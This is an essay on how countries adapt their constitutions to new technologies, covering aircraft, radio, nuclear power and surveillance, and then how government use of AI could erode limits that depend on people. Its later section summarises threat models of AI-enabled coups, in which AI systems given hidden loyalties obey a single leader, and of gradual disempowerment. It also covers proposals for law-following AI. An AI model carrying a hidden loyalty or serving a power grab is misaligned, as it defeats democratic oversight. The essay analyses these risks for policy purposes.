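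The newer search clauses seem to have had little effect on case law. In June 2014, six weeks before Missouri voted on its clause, the US Supreme Court had already ruled that police generally need a warrant to search a phone. Dinan would call such amendments court-affirming, since they give judges clearer text for something they already accept or are inclined to accept. He argues that they still make the right more durable, because a later court can't abandon it so easily, and more legitimate, because voters have approved it. In 1972 a delegate to Montana's constitutional convention defended a new privacy clause by saying it reaffirmed what the state's supreme court had already recognised. Such a clause is a reasonable safeguard, though it can look useless for years because it only matters if judges change their minds.

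In October 2021, Chile amended its constitution to address a technology that hardly anyone owned yet. The new sentence requires the law to protect brain activity in particular, and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a senator behind the change, later bought a headset that records electrical signals from the brain, made by the American company Emotiv. His free account stored the recordings on the company's servers, and he could not export them without paying. He sued, and in August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to assess the device.

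The case shows that judges will use such a clause, but it is weak evidence that Chile needed one. The plaintiff had sponsored the amendment and more or less staged a test of it. The constitution had protected personal data in general since 2018, and the Court also relied on older rights and on rules about consent to research. The amendment probably did more to draw attention to the risk than to change the result.

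### An amendment that let the police listen

Amendments can also expand the state's power. Article 13 of Germany's Basic Law makes the home inviolable, and in the census judgment the Federal Constitutional Court had assumed that this generally rules out listening devices in private homes. Police investigating organised crime wanted to use them, so the government had to seek an amendment. The proposal divided the country for years, and Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger resigned as justice minister over it.

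In January 1998 the Bundestag approved the change with 452 votes, four more than it needed. The new paragraphs let police plant microphones in homes to investigate particularly serious crimes if other methods would be disproportionately difficult or hopeless. Three judges normally had to approve the surveillance.

Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger and others challenged the amendment itself. The Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects human dignity, so the Constitutional Court could in principle have struck this one down, and two of the eight judges wanted to. In March 2004 the majority upheld the amendment but read it narrowly. It held that people must have a private core of life that the state never enters, which includes intimate conversations with a spouse. Officers must stop listening when a conversation reaches that core and delete anything they recorded of it. The Court found much of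 the implementing statute unconstitutional because it lacked these limits, and Parliament passed a stricter statute in 2005. Police had never used the microphones often, and they used them less after the ruling, partly because someone now had to listen live and judge when to switch the microphones off.

This process was more legitimate than the way American police adopted GPS trackers, because Germans argued in public about the new power before the police had it, and a two-thirds majority voted for it. Judges still made most of the final rules, and they restored a practical limit on the surveillance by making it take up officers' time.

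### Do written rights change what governments do?

Court victories are a poor guide to the effect of written rights in general, because people remember the cases in which a right worked. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested that effect statistically in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016). Using data from 186 countries over several decades, they examined whether countries with a political right in their constitution respected it more than otherwise similar countries without it. They measured respect for each right with scores based on human rights reports.

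Constitutional rights to form trade unions and political parties were associated with better protection in practice, but rights that people exercise individually, such as free speech and freedom of movement, mostly were not. Chilton and Versteeg argue that this is because unions and parties have members, money and a strong interest in defending the right that lets them exist, while a person whose speech the government suppresses usually has to fight alone. Their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) adds case studies and reports a similar pattern for religious groups, but no clear effect from constitutional bans on torture.

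Comparing similar countries reduces, but can't remove, the problem that countries don't adopt rights at random. A government that already respects unions may be more willing to write union rights into the constitution. The scores have only a few levels, so they would miss a modest improvement. Global averages can also hide a real effect in countries with strong courts. Neither work tested data protection.

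Data protection looks like an individual right, so the findings give some reason to doubt that a constitutional clause alone has much effect, and Portugal's first fifteen years are consistent with that doubt. But data protection has also produced organisations that defend it. A campaign group brought the case that ended blanket data retention in the EU. Another group, noyb, analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the Digital Omnibus in its *Ranking* (2026) to show which members of the European Parliament want to weaken privacy. Supervisory authorities have staff and legal powers that individuals lack, although they depend on the state for both.

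This suggests that a constitution should protect the enforcers as well as the right, as Article 8 of the Charter does. But that protection works only while the constitution is hard to amend. Mexico's constitution guaranteed both a right to data protection and an independent institute to enforce it. In December 2024, Congress and the states abolished the institute along with other bodies, and a government ministry took over its work, although the right is still in the constitution.

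## What decides which route a country takes?

Countries have taken anywhere from no time at all to more than 60 years to settle how their constitutions apply to a new technology.

| Technology | Country | Kind of question | Route | Years to a settled rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Switzerland | Competence | Amendment | 2 (1919–1921) |
| Aircraft | United States | Competence | Ordinary law | 19 (1919–1938) |
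| Aircraft | Australia | Competence | State laws after a failed amendment; later reinterpretation | 18 (1919–1937) |
| Radio | Canada | Competence | Reinterpretation | 10 (1922–1932) |
| Radio | Australia | Competence | Reinterpretation | 13 (1922–1935) |
| Radio | United States | Competence | Ordinary law | 5 (1922–1927) |
| Radio | United States | Rights | Reinterpretation | 21 (1922–1943) |
| Radio and television | West Germany | Competence and rights | Reinterpretation | 12 (1949–1961) |
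| Radio and television | Switzerland | Competence and rights | Amendment, at the third attempt | 62 (1922–1984) |
| Radio and television | Austria | Rights | Amendment | 52 (1922–1974) |
| Nuclear power | Switzerland | Competence | Amendment | 1 (1956–1957) |
| Nuclear power | West Germany | Competence | Amendment | 3 (1956–1959) |
| Nuclear power | United States | Competence | Ordinary law | 0 (law of 1954) |
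| Nuclear weapons: who orders their use | United States | Structure | Executive practice | 3 (1945–1948) |
| Nuclear weapons: refilling the House | United States | Structure | Not settled | 81 so far |
| Telephone | United States | Rights | Reinterpretation | 47 (1920–1967) |
| Computerised files | West Germany | Rights | Reinterpretation | 13 (1970–1983) |
| Computerised files | Brazil | Rights | Reinterpretation, then amendment | 32 (1988–2020) |
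| Internet: speech | United States | Rights | Reinterpretation | 2 (1995–1997) |
| Internet: disconnection | France | Rights | Reinterpretation | 14 (1995–2009) |
| Internet: shared government systems | Germany | Competence | Amendment | 14 (1995–2009) |
| Internet and telephone: the regulator | Mexico | Structure | Amendment, reversed in 2024 | 18 (1995–2013) |
| Biometric identity | India | Rights | Reinterpretation | 7 (2010–2017) |

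For each technology, wide use starts in the same year in every country: 1919 for aircraft, when regular passenger flights began; 1920 for the telephone, when about a third of American homes had one; 1922 for radio; 1945 for nuclear weapons; 1956 for nuclear power, when Britain opened the first full-scale station; 1970 for computerised government files; and 1995 for the internet. If a country's constitution is newer than the technology, the count starts with the constitution. India's count starts in 2010, when the government began enrolling people in Aadhaar. A rule counts as settled in the year of the statute, amendment, ruling or policy that later practice built on, even if the details changed afterwards.

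These dates are rough. Counting India from 1970, for example, would turn seven years into 47. The table also has only 23 rows from ten countries, and eight of the rows are American. The sample isn't random either, because lawyers and historians mostly write about cases that people fought over. A country that regulated radio under an old clause without anyone objecting would be easy to miss. Several countries also used more than one route for the same question. For these reasons, it is easier to use the table as evidence against an explanation than to prove one with it.

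The seven amendments took a median of 14 years and the ten court rulings took a median of 13, although people usually think of amendment as the slow route. The times for amendments varied more, with three taking three years or less and two taking more than fifty.

### How hard the constitution is to amend

The difficulty of amending a constitution only partly explains whether a country amends it or turns to judges. It fits the United States, which has no amendment in the table, and Austria, where a two-thirds vote in parliament is enough. But Switzerland and Germany account for five of the seven amendments, even though the political scientist Arend Lijphart put both in his most difficult group, along with the United States, Australia and Canada, according to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* India is an exception in the other direction, because its constitution has been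 amended more than 100 times and its right to privacy still came from judges.

How often a country uses the same amendment procedure can also vary greatly over time. Katz notes in *Why Write?* that no amendment to the US Constitution passed between 1870 and 1913, despite widespread support for votes for women and direct election of senators. Four then passed between 1913 and 1920. Members of Congress proposed 1,736 amendments in roughly the century to 1897 and another 1,370 in the next 32 years. The political pressure behind the proposals changed while Article V stayed the same.

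Political scientists have studied much larger samples, though they count amendments on every subject. Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, examined all amendments in the 50 American states since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. He found that longer constitutions are amended more often and that harder procedures slow amendment down. His equation, based on the text's length in words and the procedure's difficulty, predicted rates close to the real ones. Length probably matters because a long text contains more details that can go out of date.

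Ginsburg and Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), disputed the importance of the procedure. They argued that countries have an "amendment culture", or shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, and measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. That rate predicted how often the country amended its current constitution better than the amendment rule did. *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, a book chapter critical of their work, reports that most of the institutional variables in their analysis had no significant effect. Some results were the opposite of those expected, with higher voting thresholds associated with more amendments.

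The United States shows the problem with this measure of amendment culture. Its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, so the country gets the lowest possible score. But any amendment needed the consent of all thirteen states, as Katz points out, so the score may reflect that rule rather than the country's culture.

*Cultural Theories* makes this objection more generally. Most of the democracies it covers kept an equally demanding amendment procedure when they replaced their constitution, so the procedure could explain a steady rate of amendment. The chapter also reports a simulation in which a rule and past amendments each had a true effect of 0.8. In a sample of 100, the estimated effect was only 0.1 for the rule and almost 1 for past amendments. Ginsburg and Melton's method could therefore hide even a large effect of amendment rules.

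Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, measured culture more directly, using surveys of national attitudes. Individualistic countries amended more often, and countries whose people disliked uncertainty amended less. Once they included these attitudes, the amendment rate under a country's previous constitution no longer had a significant effect. But it is not clear what the surveys measure. *Cultural Theories* finds that, across 28 democracies, countries that score higher on individualism tend to have higher income taxes, which one would not expect of individualists.

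The difficulty of amending a constitution probably has some effect on which route a country takes. Dixon and Holden (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, found that American states with larger legislatures amend their constitutions less often, perhaps because there are more people to persuade. But difficulty cannot explain why a country accepts one amendment and rejects another under the same procedure.

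### Two Swiss votes in 1957

In March 1957 Swiss voters rejected a constitutional article on broadcasting, and in November they accepted one on nuclear energy by a wide margin. The amendment procedure, the powers of the courts and the all-male electorate were the same in both votes, and both articles were mainly about giving the federation a power. The difficulty of amendment, the strength of the courts and the kind of question therefore cannot explain the different results.

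Agreement among the parties fits the results much better. Two parties opposed the broadcasting article, and none opposed the nuclear one. In the later votes on broadcasting, left-wing parties opposed the 1976 text, which lost, and no party opposed the 1984 text, which won in every canton.

But the two proposals of 1957 differed in other ways that may explain why the parties agreed on only one of them. Radio listeners feared they would have to pay for television, while nobody yet lived near a nuclear power station. Rejecting the broadcasting article also did less harm than rejecting the nuclear article would have done. The old postal clause already covered masts and cables, and the government could go on issuing broadcasting licences, but for nuclear energy the government had only one-off decrees. Agreement is easier before a technology has burdened anyone, and when a no vote would leave a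 gap in the law.

West Germany similarly took different routes for nuclear energy and television. Its nuclear amendment failed when the government proposed it in 1956 but passed in 1959, after the opposition had introduced its own bill. Chancellor Adenauer could not have passed an amendment on television without the votes of the states that had refused to join his television company, so judges decided that dispute.

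Agreement among parties is the usual way to get the votes that the amendment procedure requires, but it isn't always sufficient or necessary. Australia's aviation amendment of 1937 failed even though all the main party leaders supported it. In Mexico in 2024, the governing party and its allies had enough seats to amend the constitution over the opposition's objections.

### Which questions reach a judge

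Whether a question concerns rights or competence is a better guide to when judges act than to when countries amend. Judges settled seven of the eight cases in the table that concern only rights; the exception is Austria's broadcasting law. Of the ten cases that concern only competence, four led to amendments, four to ordinary laws and two to court rulings.

One reason is that rights disputes tend to produce someone with a motive to sue, such as a man whose telephone the police have tapped. Rights clauses also tend to be short and general, which gives judges room to interpret them. Questions of structure often lack a suitable plaintiff. It is hard to see who could sue over the president's sole control of nuclear weapons, or over the quorum of a House that has lost most of its members, before an emergency makes the question urgent. Executive practice settled the question of nuclear control,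 but the quorum question remains unsettled.

Courts also need the power to overrule the legislature. The US Congress could pass a law on aircraft and wait to see whether judges accepted it. Swiss judges could not strike down a federal statute, so politicians with doubts about a federal power put the question to the voters.

Strong courts can also cause amendments. Germany amended the Basic Law to allow shared government computing and police microphones in private homes, both times because of what judges had said in earlier rulings. A court's strength also doesn't predict which way it will rule. Australia's High Court let the federal parliament regulate radio in 1935 but refused it full control of aircraft a year later.

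### How much room the old words leave

Those two Australian rulings seem to have depended on the words "other like services". A dispute about closed-circuit television in American courtrooms is a closer test of whether wording matters, because the technology and the right were the same. *Maryland v. Craig* (1990) allowed a child's televised testimony despite the Sixth Amendment's right to be "confronted with" witnesses. Several state constitutions instead gave the accused a right to meet witnesses "face to face". Dinan reports that the supreme courts of Illinois and Pennsylvania held that these words ruled out televised testimony. Voters then replaced the phrase with a right to be "confronted" with witnesses, in Illinois in 1994 and in Pennsylvania in 1995 and again in 2003.

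The more specific phrase therefore led to an amendment and the more general one to a reinterpretation. But how broadly a phrase can be interpreted depends partly on who interprets it. Austrian and German judges, for example, read similar clauses on post and telecommunications in opposite ways, seven years apart.

Some drafters make constitutions specific on purpose. Using data on democratic national constitutions and state constitutions, Versteeg and Zackin (2016) found in *Constitutions Unentrenched* that most democratic constitutions are now revised frequently. They did not rely on amendment rules to measure entrenchment, because political habits affect how those rules work in practice. In each period they studied when a region had moved away from highly entrenched constitutions, they found drafters who wanted to limit the discretion of judges and officials by writing very specific provisions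 and updating them as circumstances changed.

If they are right, a country may partly choose its route long before a technology appears, through how detailed it makes its constitution. Detailed rules constrain judges but need amending when the details become outdated, as Portugal found with its clause on punched-card records. General clauses last longer, but judges end up updating their meaning. The Swiss have often taken a middle course, amending their constitution for a new technology but leaving most of the detail to parliament.

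### Whether amendment replaces reinterpretation

Amendment and reinterpretation may be substitutes, so that a country that does more of one needs less of the other. Strauss's account of the United States relies on this idea. Orth and colleagues likewise describe judges in four federations adapting constitutions that are difficult to amend. Rappaport goes further, arguing that change made by courts removes the reason to campaign for an amendment.

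The American states are a good place to test this because they amend their constitutions often. The Brennan Center's *Constitutional Amendment Processes in the 50 States* reports around 7,000 amendments to the current state constitutions, compared with 27 to the federal one. States average 1.3 amendments a year, according to Marshfield (2020), who notes that many scholars treat such frequent change as a sign that something has gone wrong.

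Even in these states, the two routes may not be simple substitutes. Marshfield suggested in an earlier article, *Courts and Informal Constitutional Change in the States*, that formal amendment may encourage court-made change. That is plausible, because new text gives judges more to interpret, and judges may be bolder when they know that voters can correct them.

Vermont is a possible example. In 1975 its supreme court abandoned its earlier position and held that the state constitution did not let judges refuse bail merely because a defendant was dangerous. It added that if the constitution's bail guarantee was mistaken, "it is up to the people to effect change". Voters changed the guarantee in 1982 and again in 1994, as Dinan recounts. One case can't show how judges behave in general, and a link between frequent amendment and active courts could have another cause. For example, people in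 some states may argue about their constitutions more, which would lead to both.

Dinan's survey of changes to state bills of rights shows that amendments respond to courts in different ways. Most encourage judges to protect a right more strongly, often one the judges already favour. Others bypass judges who won't act. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that governments could take private land for economic development, a dozen states amended their constitutions to forbid such takings. Some amendments overturn a ruling, as when Californians restored the death penalty in 1972, six months after their supreme court had struck it down. Others try to prevent one. Of the 31 state amendments against same-sex marriage adopted between 1998 and 2012, only California's overturned a state supreme court ruling that had legalised it.

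Dinan argues that amendments make a right more durable and legitimate, and that they also give a group that loses in court a second chance with the voters, so less depends on who becomes a judge. These are real benefits, but the state amendments banning same-sex marriage show that easy amendment also lets a majority restrict a minority's rights before any court in the state has ruled on them. Federal courts had already blocked many of these amendments by 2015, when the US Supreme Court reinterpreted the federal Constitution and made the rest unenforceable.

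## What would AI let a state do, and which constitutional limits would that weaken?

Like aircraft, radio and reactors, artificial intelligence (AI) gives governments something new to regulate, but they can also use it to do their own work. Software can now read a file, watch a camera feed or draft a decision, tasks that used to require an official. This matters for constitutions because governments are restrained partly by having to hire people, pay them and get them to cooperate. GPS trackers weakened that restraint on one police task, and AI could weaken it on many at once.

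### What governments already do with AI

AI has probably changed a state's capacity to find things out more than its capacity to decide, administer or enforce. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor who used to work at the US Justice Department, gives several American examples. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company whose customers include federal and state police, holds more than 60 billion images. In the Pentagon's Project Maven, 20 people do analysis that once took 2,000. That comparison comes from army targeting exercises, so it may not hold for other work.

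London's Metropolitan Police reports that in the year to September 2025, its cameras compared about 3.1 million faces with lists of wanted people, which led to 962 arrests and, by the force's own count, ten false alerts. At that error rate, checking every face in a city of ten million once a day would produce about 30 false alerts daily.

Governments also use AI to help make decisions, with mixed results. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, used a language model (software trained to read and write text) to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and found that the model read only the first few pages of each contract. It sometimes valued contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. A British government tool did better that year on a simpler job.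 It sorted more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into much the same themes as officials had found.

Better analysis does not always lead to better decisions. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that even technically good evidence fails to inform a decision if it arrives at the wrong time or goes to the wrong people.

In administration, AI has mostly assisted officials. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a US government inventory, begun in 2023, that listed more than 1,000 federal uses. Most produced data, simplified it or supported a human decision. The paper found no AI agents in the inventory, meaning systems that carry out varied tasks with little supervision. The Government Accountability Office found that uses of generative AI at selected agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.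 In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, began a six-state trial in which companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, though a clinician must confirm any refusal.

Automated enforcement is furthest along on computer networks, where the federal cybersecurity agency's systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. Elsewhere, people still do the enforcing. In April 2025, the immigration agency ICE ordered a $30 million system from the software company Palantir to help choose people for deportation and track their cases, but officers make the arrests. An AI-controlled F-16 fighter has fought human pilots only in mock combat.

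AI-run agencies and automated police forces are still projections. Rozenshtein expected AI to be able to handle large software projects, do weeks of independent research and produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest. The prediction about mathematics had come true by late 2026, so the technical forecast looks cautious, if anything. How much work governments will hand over to AI is harder to predict.

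### Legal limits that depend on people

Several constitutional limits work partly because of a practical limit that no text mentions.

| Constitutional limit | Practical limit behind it | What software could change |
|---|---|---|
| Police need a warrant for a search | Watching people in public takes officers' time | A model can watch every camera and read every record |
| Only the legislature can create crimes and set penalties | Police and prosecutors cannot pursue every offence | Old penalties fall on far more people |
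| Separate branches hold separate powers | Officials can question, delay or refuse orders | Software carries out the order, or reports officials who don't |
| Civilian leaders control the armed forces under the law | Soldiers have to be willing to act | Machines need no persuading |

**Continuous surveillance.** AI can analyse tracking data that detectives once had to go through themselves. Bullock and colleagues expect models to analyse camera footage continuously, whereas officers now usually check it after someone reports a crime. Many cities already have the cameras, so police could build a searchable record of everyone's movements in public without doing anything that would count as a search under the Supreme Court's older rulings. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* strengthen protection for phone data held by companies, but neither case was about cameras that the police own.

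**Patchy enforcement.** Legislatures often set high penalties knowing that the police will catch few offenders. Suppose an offence carries a $500 fine but only one offence in a hundred is fined, so the average fine per offence is $5. If software detects every offence, the average rises to $500 without any change in the law. Rozenshtein argues that this would make American law much harsher than Congress intended.

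AI could also change how lawyers read the Constitution. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, partly because agencies must choose how to spend limited resources. The Constitution also tells the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Rozenshtein suggests that if detection costs almost nothing, a president could read those words as permission, or even a duty, to pursue every violation.

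The argument for a duty is currently weak, because detection is only the first step in enforcement. By 2025, American immigration courts had a backlog of more than three million cases. A complete list of people who had overstayed their visas would lengthen that backlog unless the government also automated the hearings.

Strict enforcement might also have a benefit. Bullock and colleagues point out that it would expose laws that people tolerate only because the police rarely apply them. Voters who dislike those laws could then ask for better ones. In 2022 Tesla recalled its driving software because it let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Bullock and colleagues say the software had learned this from human driving data, although the recall notice described a feature that worked only under set conditions. Either way, regulators could correct every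 car at once, which they could not do with human drivers.

**Officials who can refuse.** In 1952 President Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein thinks the difficulty of getting orders carried out has limited presidents more than any legal rule. Under the unitary executive theory, which the Supreme Court has increasingly accepted, the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. But a president can have that control without knowing what the branch's nearly three million employees are doing.

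AI could supply that knowledge in stages, starting with software that reads employees' messages. Rozenshtein reports that DOGE used a language model, Meta's Llama 2, to classify federal workers' replies to a January 2025 email offering deferred resignation. The same software could look for dissent, though he does not show that DOGE used it that way. Next, a model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo against what the president would probably want, even on wetland permits the president had never considered. Later, software could do the work itself, leaving fewer people who could object.

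Some historical evidence suggests that monitoring affects how governments grow. Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, as railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times. They found that the bureaucracy grew when politicians could better monitor distant officials. But this finding is about growth, and larger bureaucracies may also have had more people who could resist.

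Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that even simple software can remove a human check. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared the income welfare recipients reported with averages from their annual tax data, and sent debt notices with little checking by staff. The method was unlawful, and the government eventually repaid or cancelled about A$1.8 billion claimed from more than 400,000 people. But the scheme had gone ahead even though government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method lacked a legal basis. Officials often don't refuse even when they can, so replacing them may sometimes remove less protection than it seems.

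**Soldiers who must consent.** Jan Kulveit and colleagues give the most general version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think states serve people largely because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Security forces can restrain a ruler by turning against the government or by refusing an order. In August 1991, for example, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the parliament building, and its officers refused.

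Nuclear missiles already let very few people start a war, and autonomous police and infantry could let very few people govern a city, which missiles can't do. A government that had such forces would no longer need to worry about whether its troops would fire on a crowd. No government has them yet. Of the four practical limits, the need for troops who are willing to obey is the furthest from failing, but it is probably the most dangerous to lose, because people rely on it when elections and courts have already failed.

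### Who would gain, and would anyone have to plan it?

People who accept most of this reasoning still disagree about who would end up with more power. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the economist Samuel Hammond compares AI to cheap glasses that see through walls. He writes that society could respond by giving up on privacy, building thicker walls, or creating a state powerful enough to inspect everyone's glasses.

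Hammond expects the American government to grow weaker overall, because constitutional rights bind it much more than they bind companies, and companies adopt AI faster. The Fifth Amendment says a suspect can't be forced to testify against himself, so he could refuse a lie-detector test, but a private business could scan the face of everyone who walks in. Monitoring would therefore shift to private companies.

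Hammond forecasts that in the 2030s, tax advisers and litigants will use AI to overwhelm the tax authority and the courts, and people who can afford it will turn to private security and private arbitration. He cites the taxi trade as a precedent. Within about five years of the arrival of ride-hailing apps, he writes, taxis' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips in New York fell from about 90 percent to 10, and the apps took over much of the control of quality from a public commission. The comparison is useful but limited, because a city can regulate ride-hailing companies, as New York does.

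Hammond wrote in 2023 that the power of the presidency had reached its "nadir". Two years later Rozenshtein called its expansion "breathtaking". They may both be right about AI, because a government can lose power to companies while its president gains power over Congress, the courts and the civil service. Hammond's later paper with Bullock and Krier allows for both dangers. It draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally strong. AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work could push a country out of that corridor, into either despotism or a state too weak to govern.

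A shift of power to companies would also put that power beyond the reach of most constitutional rights. Simoncini (2026), in *The Constitutional Dimension of AI*, describes "cybernetic power", the ability to govern behaviour by controlling the information people receive. It does not matter much whether a government or a company holds that power, so Simoncini wants protection to start when engineers design a system. Rozenshtein points to a gap on the government's side too, because American free speech law does not limit what the government itself may say. Courts developed that rule when sending every citizen a different message would have required a huge number of writers.

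Another disagreement is about intent. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), worry about a small group that sets out to seize power. A head of state might fill the government and army with AI systems that obey only him. A developer might give the systems a hidden loyalty, or a few people might have sole access to the most capable ones. In each case AI replaces the accomplices earlier plotters needed, any of whom could have revealed the plot.

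Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In their scenario, each government automates to save money and keep up with rivals. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI to advise them and to write and apply the law, and the state depends less on ordinary people's work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil states, whose rulers can often ignore citizens because they don't need to tax them.

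Norway is a counterexample, since it drew enormous revenue from oil and stayed democratic, though it already had a strong parliament, courts and civil service when it found the oil. This suggests that a country's existing institutions matter when the money arrives, and that they can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens that helped create them, at least for some decades. The two theories also call for different precautions, because auditors can look for a hidden loyalty in a military system, but a slow decline in the state's need for its citizens has no culprit for them to find.

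### Building the refusal into the software

One response to the danger of software that never refuses orders is to build software that refuses illegal ones. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should require this of AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings. They call agents that will break the law for their users "AI henchmen". Older proposals of this kind meant translating a few rules into code, but current models can read statutes and judgments directly. Suing the government afterwards is a poor substitute, because immunity rules often protect both the state and its employees.

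O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that before using an AI agent, governments should verify that it will obey the law even when someone instructs it not to. Their proposal would also place legal duties on the agents themselves without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to a similar category that already exists in Spanish law, entities without legal personality.

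An AI agent that reliably refused illegal orders might have stopped Robodebt, which human managers failed to do. But officials have often restrained governments by delaying lawful orders they thought unwise, and a law-following agent would carry those orders out at once. It would also enforce a harsh law against everybody if that were legal. This design therefore does little to restrain a government that acts within the law but has too much capacity.

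For now, AI companies sometimes refuse to let a government use their models for certain purposes. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A government can avoid such refusals by using a model that anyone can download. Rozenshtein notes that Meta had no way to stop DOGE from using Llama, its downloadable model.

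A more basic difficulty is that an AI agent has to follow somebody's interpretation of the law. In government, that interpretation would usually come from the executive, which has interpreted legal terms very broadly before.

### How remote strikes changed the word "hostilities"

After Vietnam, Congress tried to protect its power to declare war by passing the War Powers Resolution of 1973 over President Nixon's veto. Once a president sends forces into "hostilities", he has 60 days to get approval from Congress or stop, with up to 30 more days to withdraw safely. The statute does not define "hostilities", but a House committee said in 1973 that it had chosen the word over "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader.

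American aircraft began bombing Libya on 19 March 2011, and the 60 days ran out in May without congressional approval. In June Barack Obama's administration told Congress that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities. Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer, gave the Senate four reasons: the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using modest force, including missiles fired from drones. There were no American troops on the ground and no sustained exchanges of fire.

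Senior lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon had reportedly advised Obama that the operation did count as hostilities. Many members of Congress thought it absurd to say that bombing another country did not count as hostilities. The House refused to authorise the operation, but on the same day it refused to restrict its funding. Ten members sued, and a judge dismissed the case because they lacked standing.

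Donald Trump's administration went further in 2025. On 2 September the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs, and by the 60-day mark in early November it had killed more than 60 people. T. Elliot Gaiser, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told members of Congress that the 60-day limit did not apply. According to press reports, the administration reasoned that the people on the boats could not endanger Americans because drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes.

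Koh had relied on four factors together, but the 2025 argument rests mainly on one, the safety of American personnel. Critics, including the former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane, replied that killing people with missiles is plainly hostile whether or not the targets can shoot back. They also noted that the administration had told Congress it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and had used that claim to justify the killing. It is hard to see how an armed conflict could involve no hostilities, since the drafters chose "hostilities" as the broader term.

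The executive's reading has some merit. Congress passed the 1973 law with Vietnam in mind, where about 58,000 Americans had died, and a law meant to prevent such losses from recurring may not need to cover operations that put no Americans at risk. But Congress also wanted a say in whether the country fights at all, and a drone strike can start a war just as a piloted strike can.

No court has ruled on either reading, and Congress has not amended the statute. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop the boat strikes. Executive practice changed, helped by aircraft whose pilots stay out of range. If the legal test is danger to Americans, each further step in automation puts more fighting outside the 60-day limit. A law-following AI in the Pentagon that accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions would have treated the boat strikes as outside that limit.

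### Slow offices and better-equipped watchdogs

The strongest reason to doubt the more dramatic forecasts is that governments adopt technology slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that building products around a new capability takes much longer than inventing it, and that organisations then take years to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as they are in much of government.

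Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no settled procedure for acting on the warnings, so its response was slow and inconsistent. In Britain, 20,000 civil servants who tried an AI assistant in late 2024 reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but a separate evaluation at the business department found no good evidence that its staff had become more productive.

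Slow adoption is less reassuring when a government is in a hurry and will tolerate errors. Within months of its creation, DOGE used language models to read employees' emails and veterans' contracts, without redesigning any office. Surveillance may also spread faster than better services, because police can use a list of suspects that contains some errors, while a pension office has to get each case right. Constitutional limits could therefore weaken before the public sees much improvement in how government works.

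The other reply to the pessimists is that AI also helps the institutions that watch the government. Bullock and colleagues imagine software that continuously audits agencies, helps legislators see whether officials are carrying out their laws, and represents citizens in disputes with the state. AI could make the state fairer too. They say an automated American tax system singles out poor families who claim a particular credit, because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

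Rozenshtein, who also wants governments to use AI, suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until Congress defunded it in 1995. He would also give courts access to their own AI experts.

These gains depend on who has the information. Even if a congressional committee buys the same model as the Pentagon, it cannot analyse records that the Pentagon keeps secret. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls military AI a "double black box", because outsiders can see neither how the system reaches its conclusions nor the classified operation around it. Similarly, an AI lawyer can help citizens challenge a benefit decision they have been told about, but not surveillance that nobody has disclosed. AI is therefore likely to strengthen outside checks most in taxes, benefits and licensing, where people receive a decision and can usually appeal, and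 least in policing, intelligence and war.

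## Which routes are governments taking for AI so far?

Most binding rules on AI come from ordinary law and executive practice. Politicians in several places have proposed constitutional amendments, but none is known to have taken effect.

| Place and date | Proposed amendment | Kind of question | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, July 2025 | Gives Congress power to legislate on AI | Competence | Introduced |
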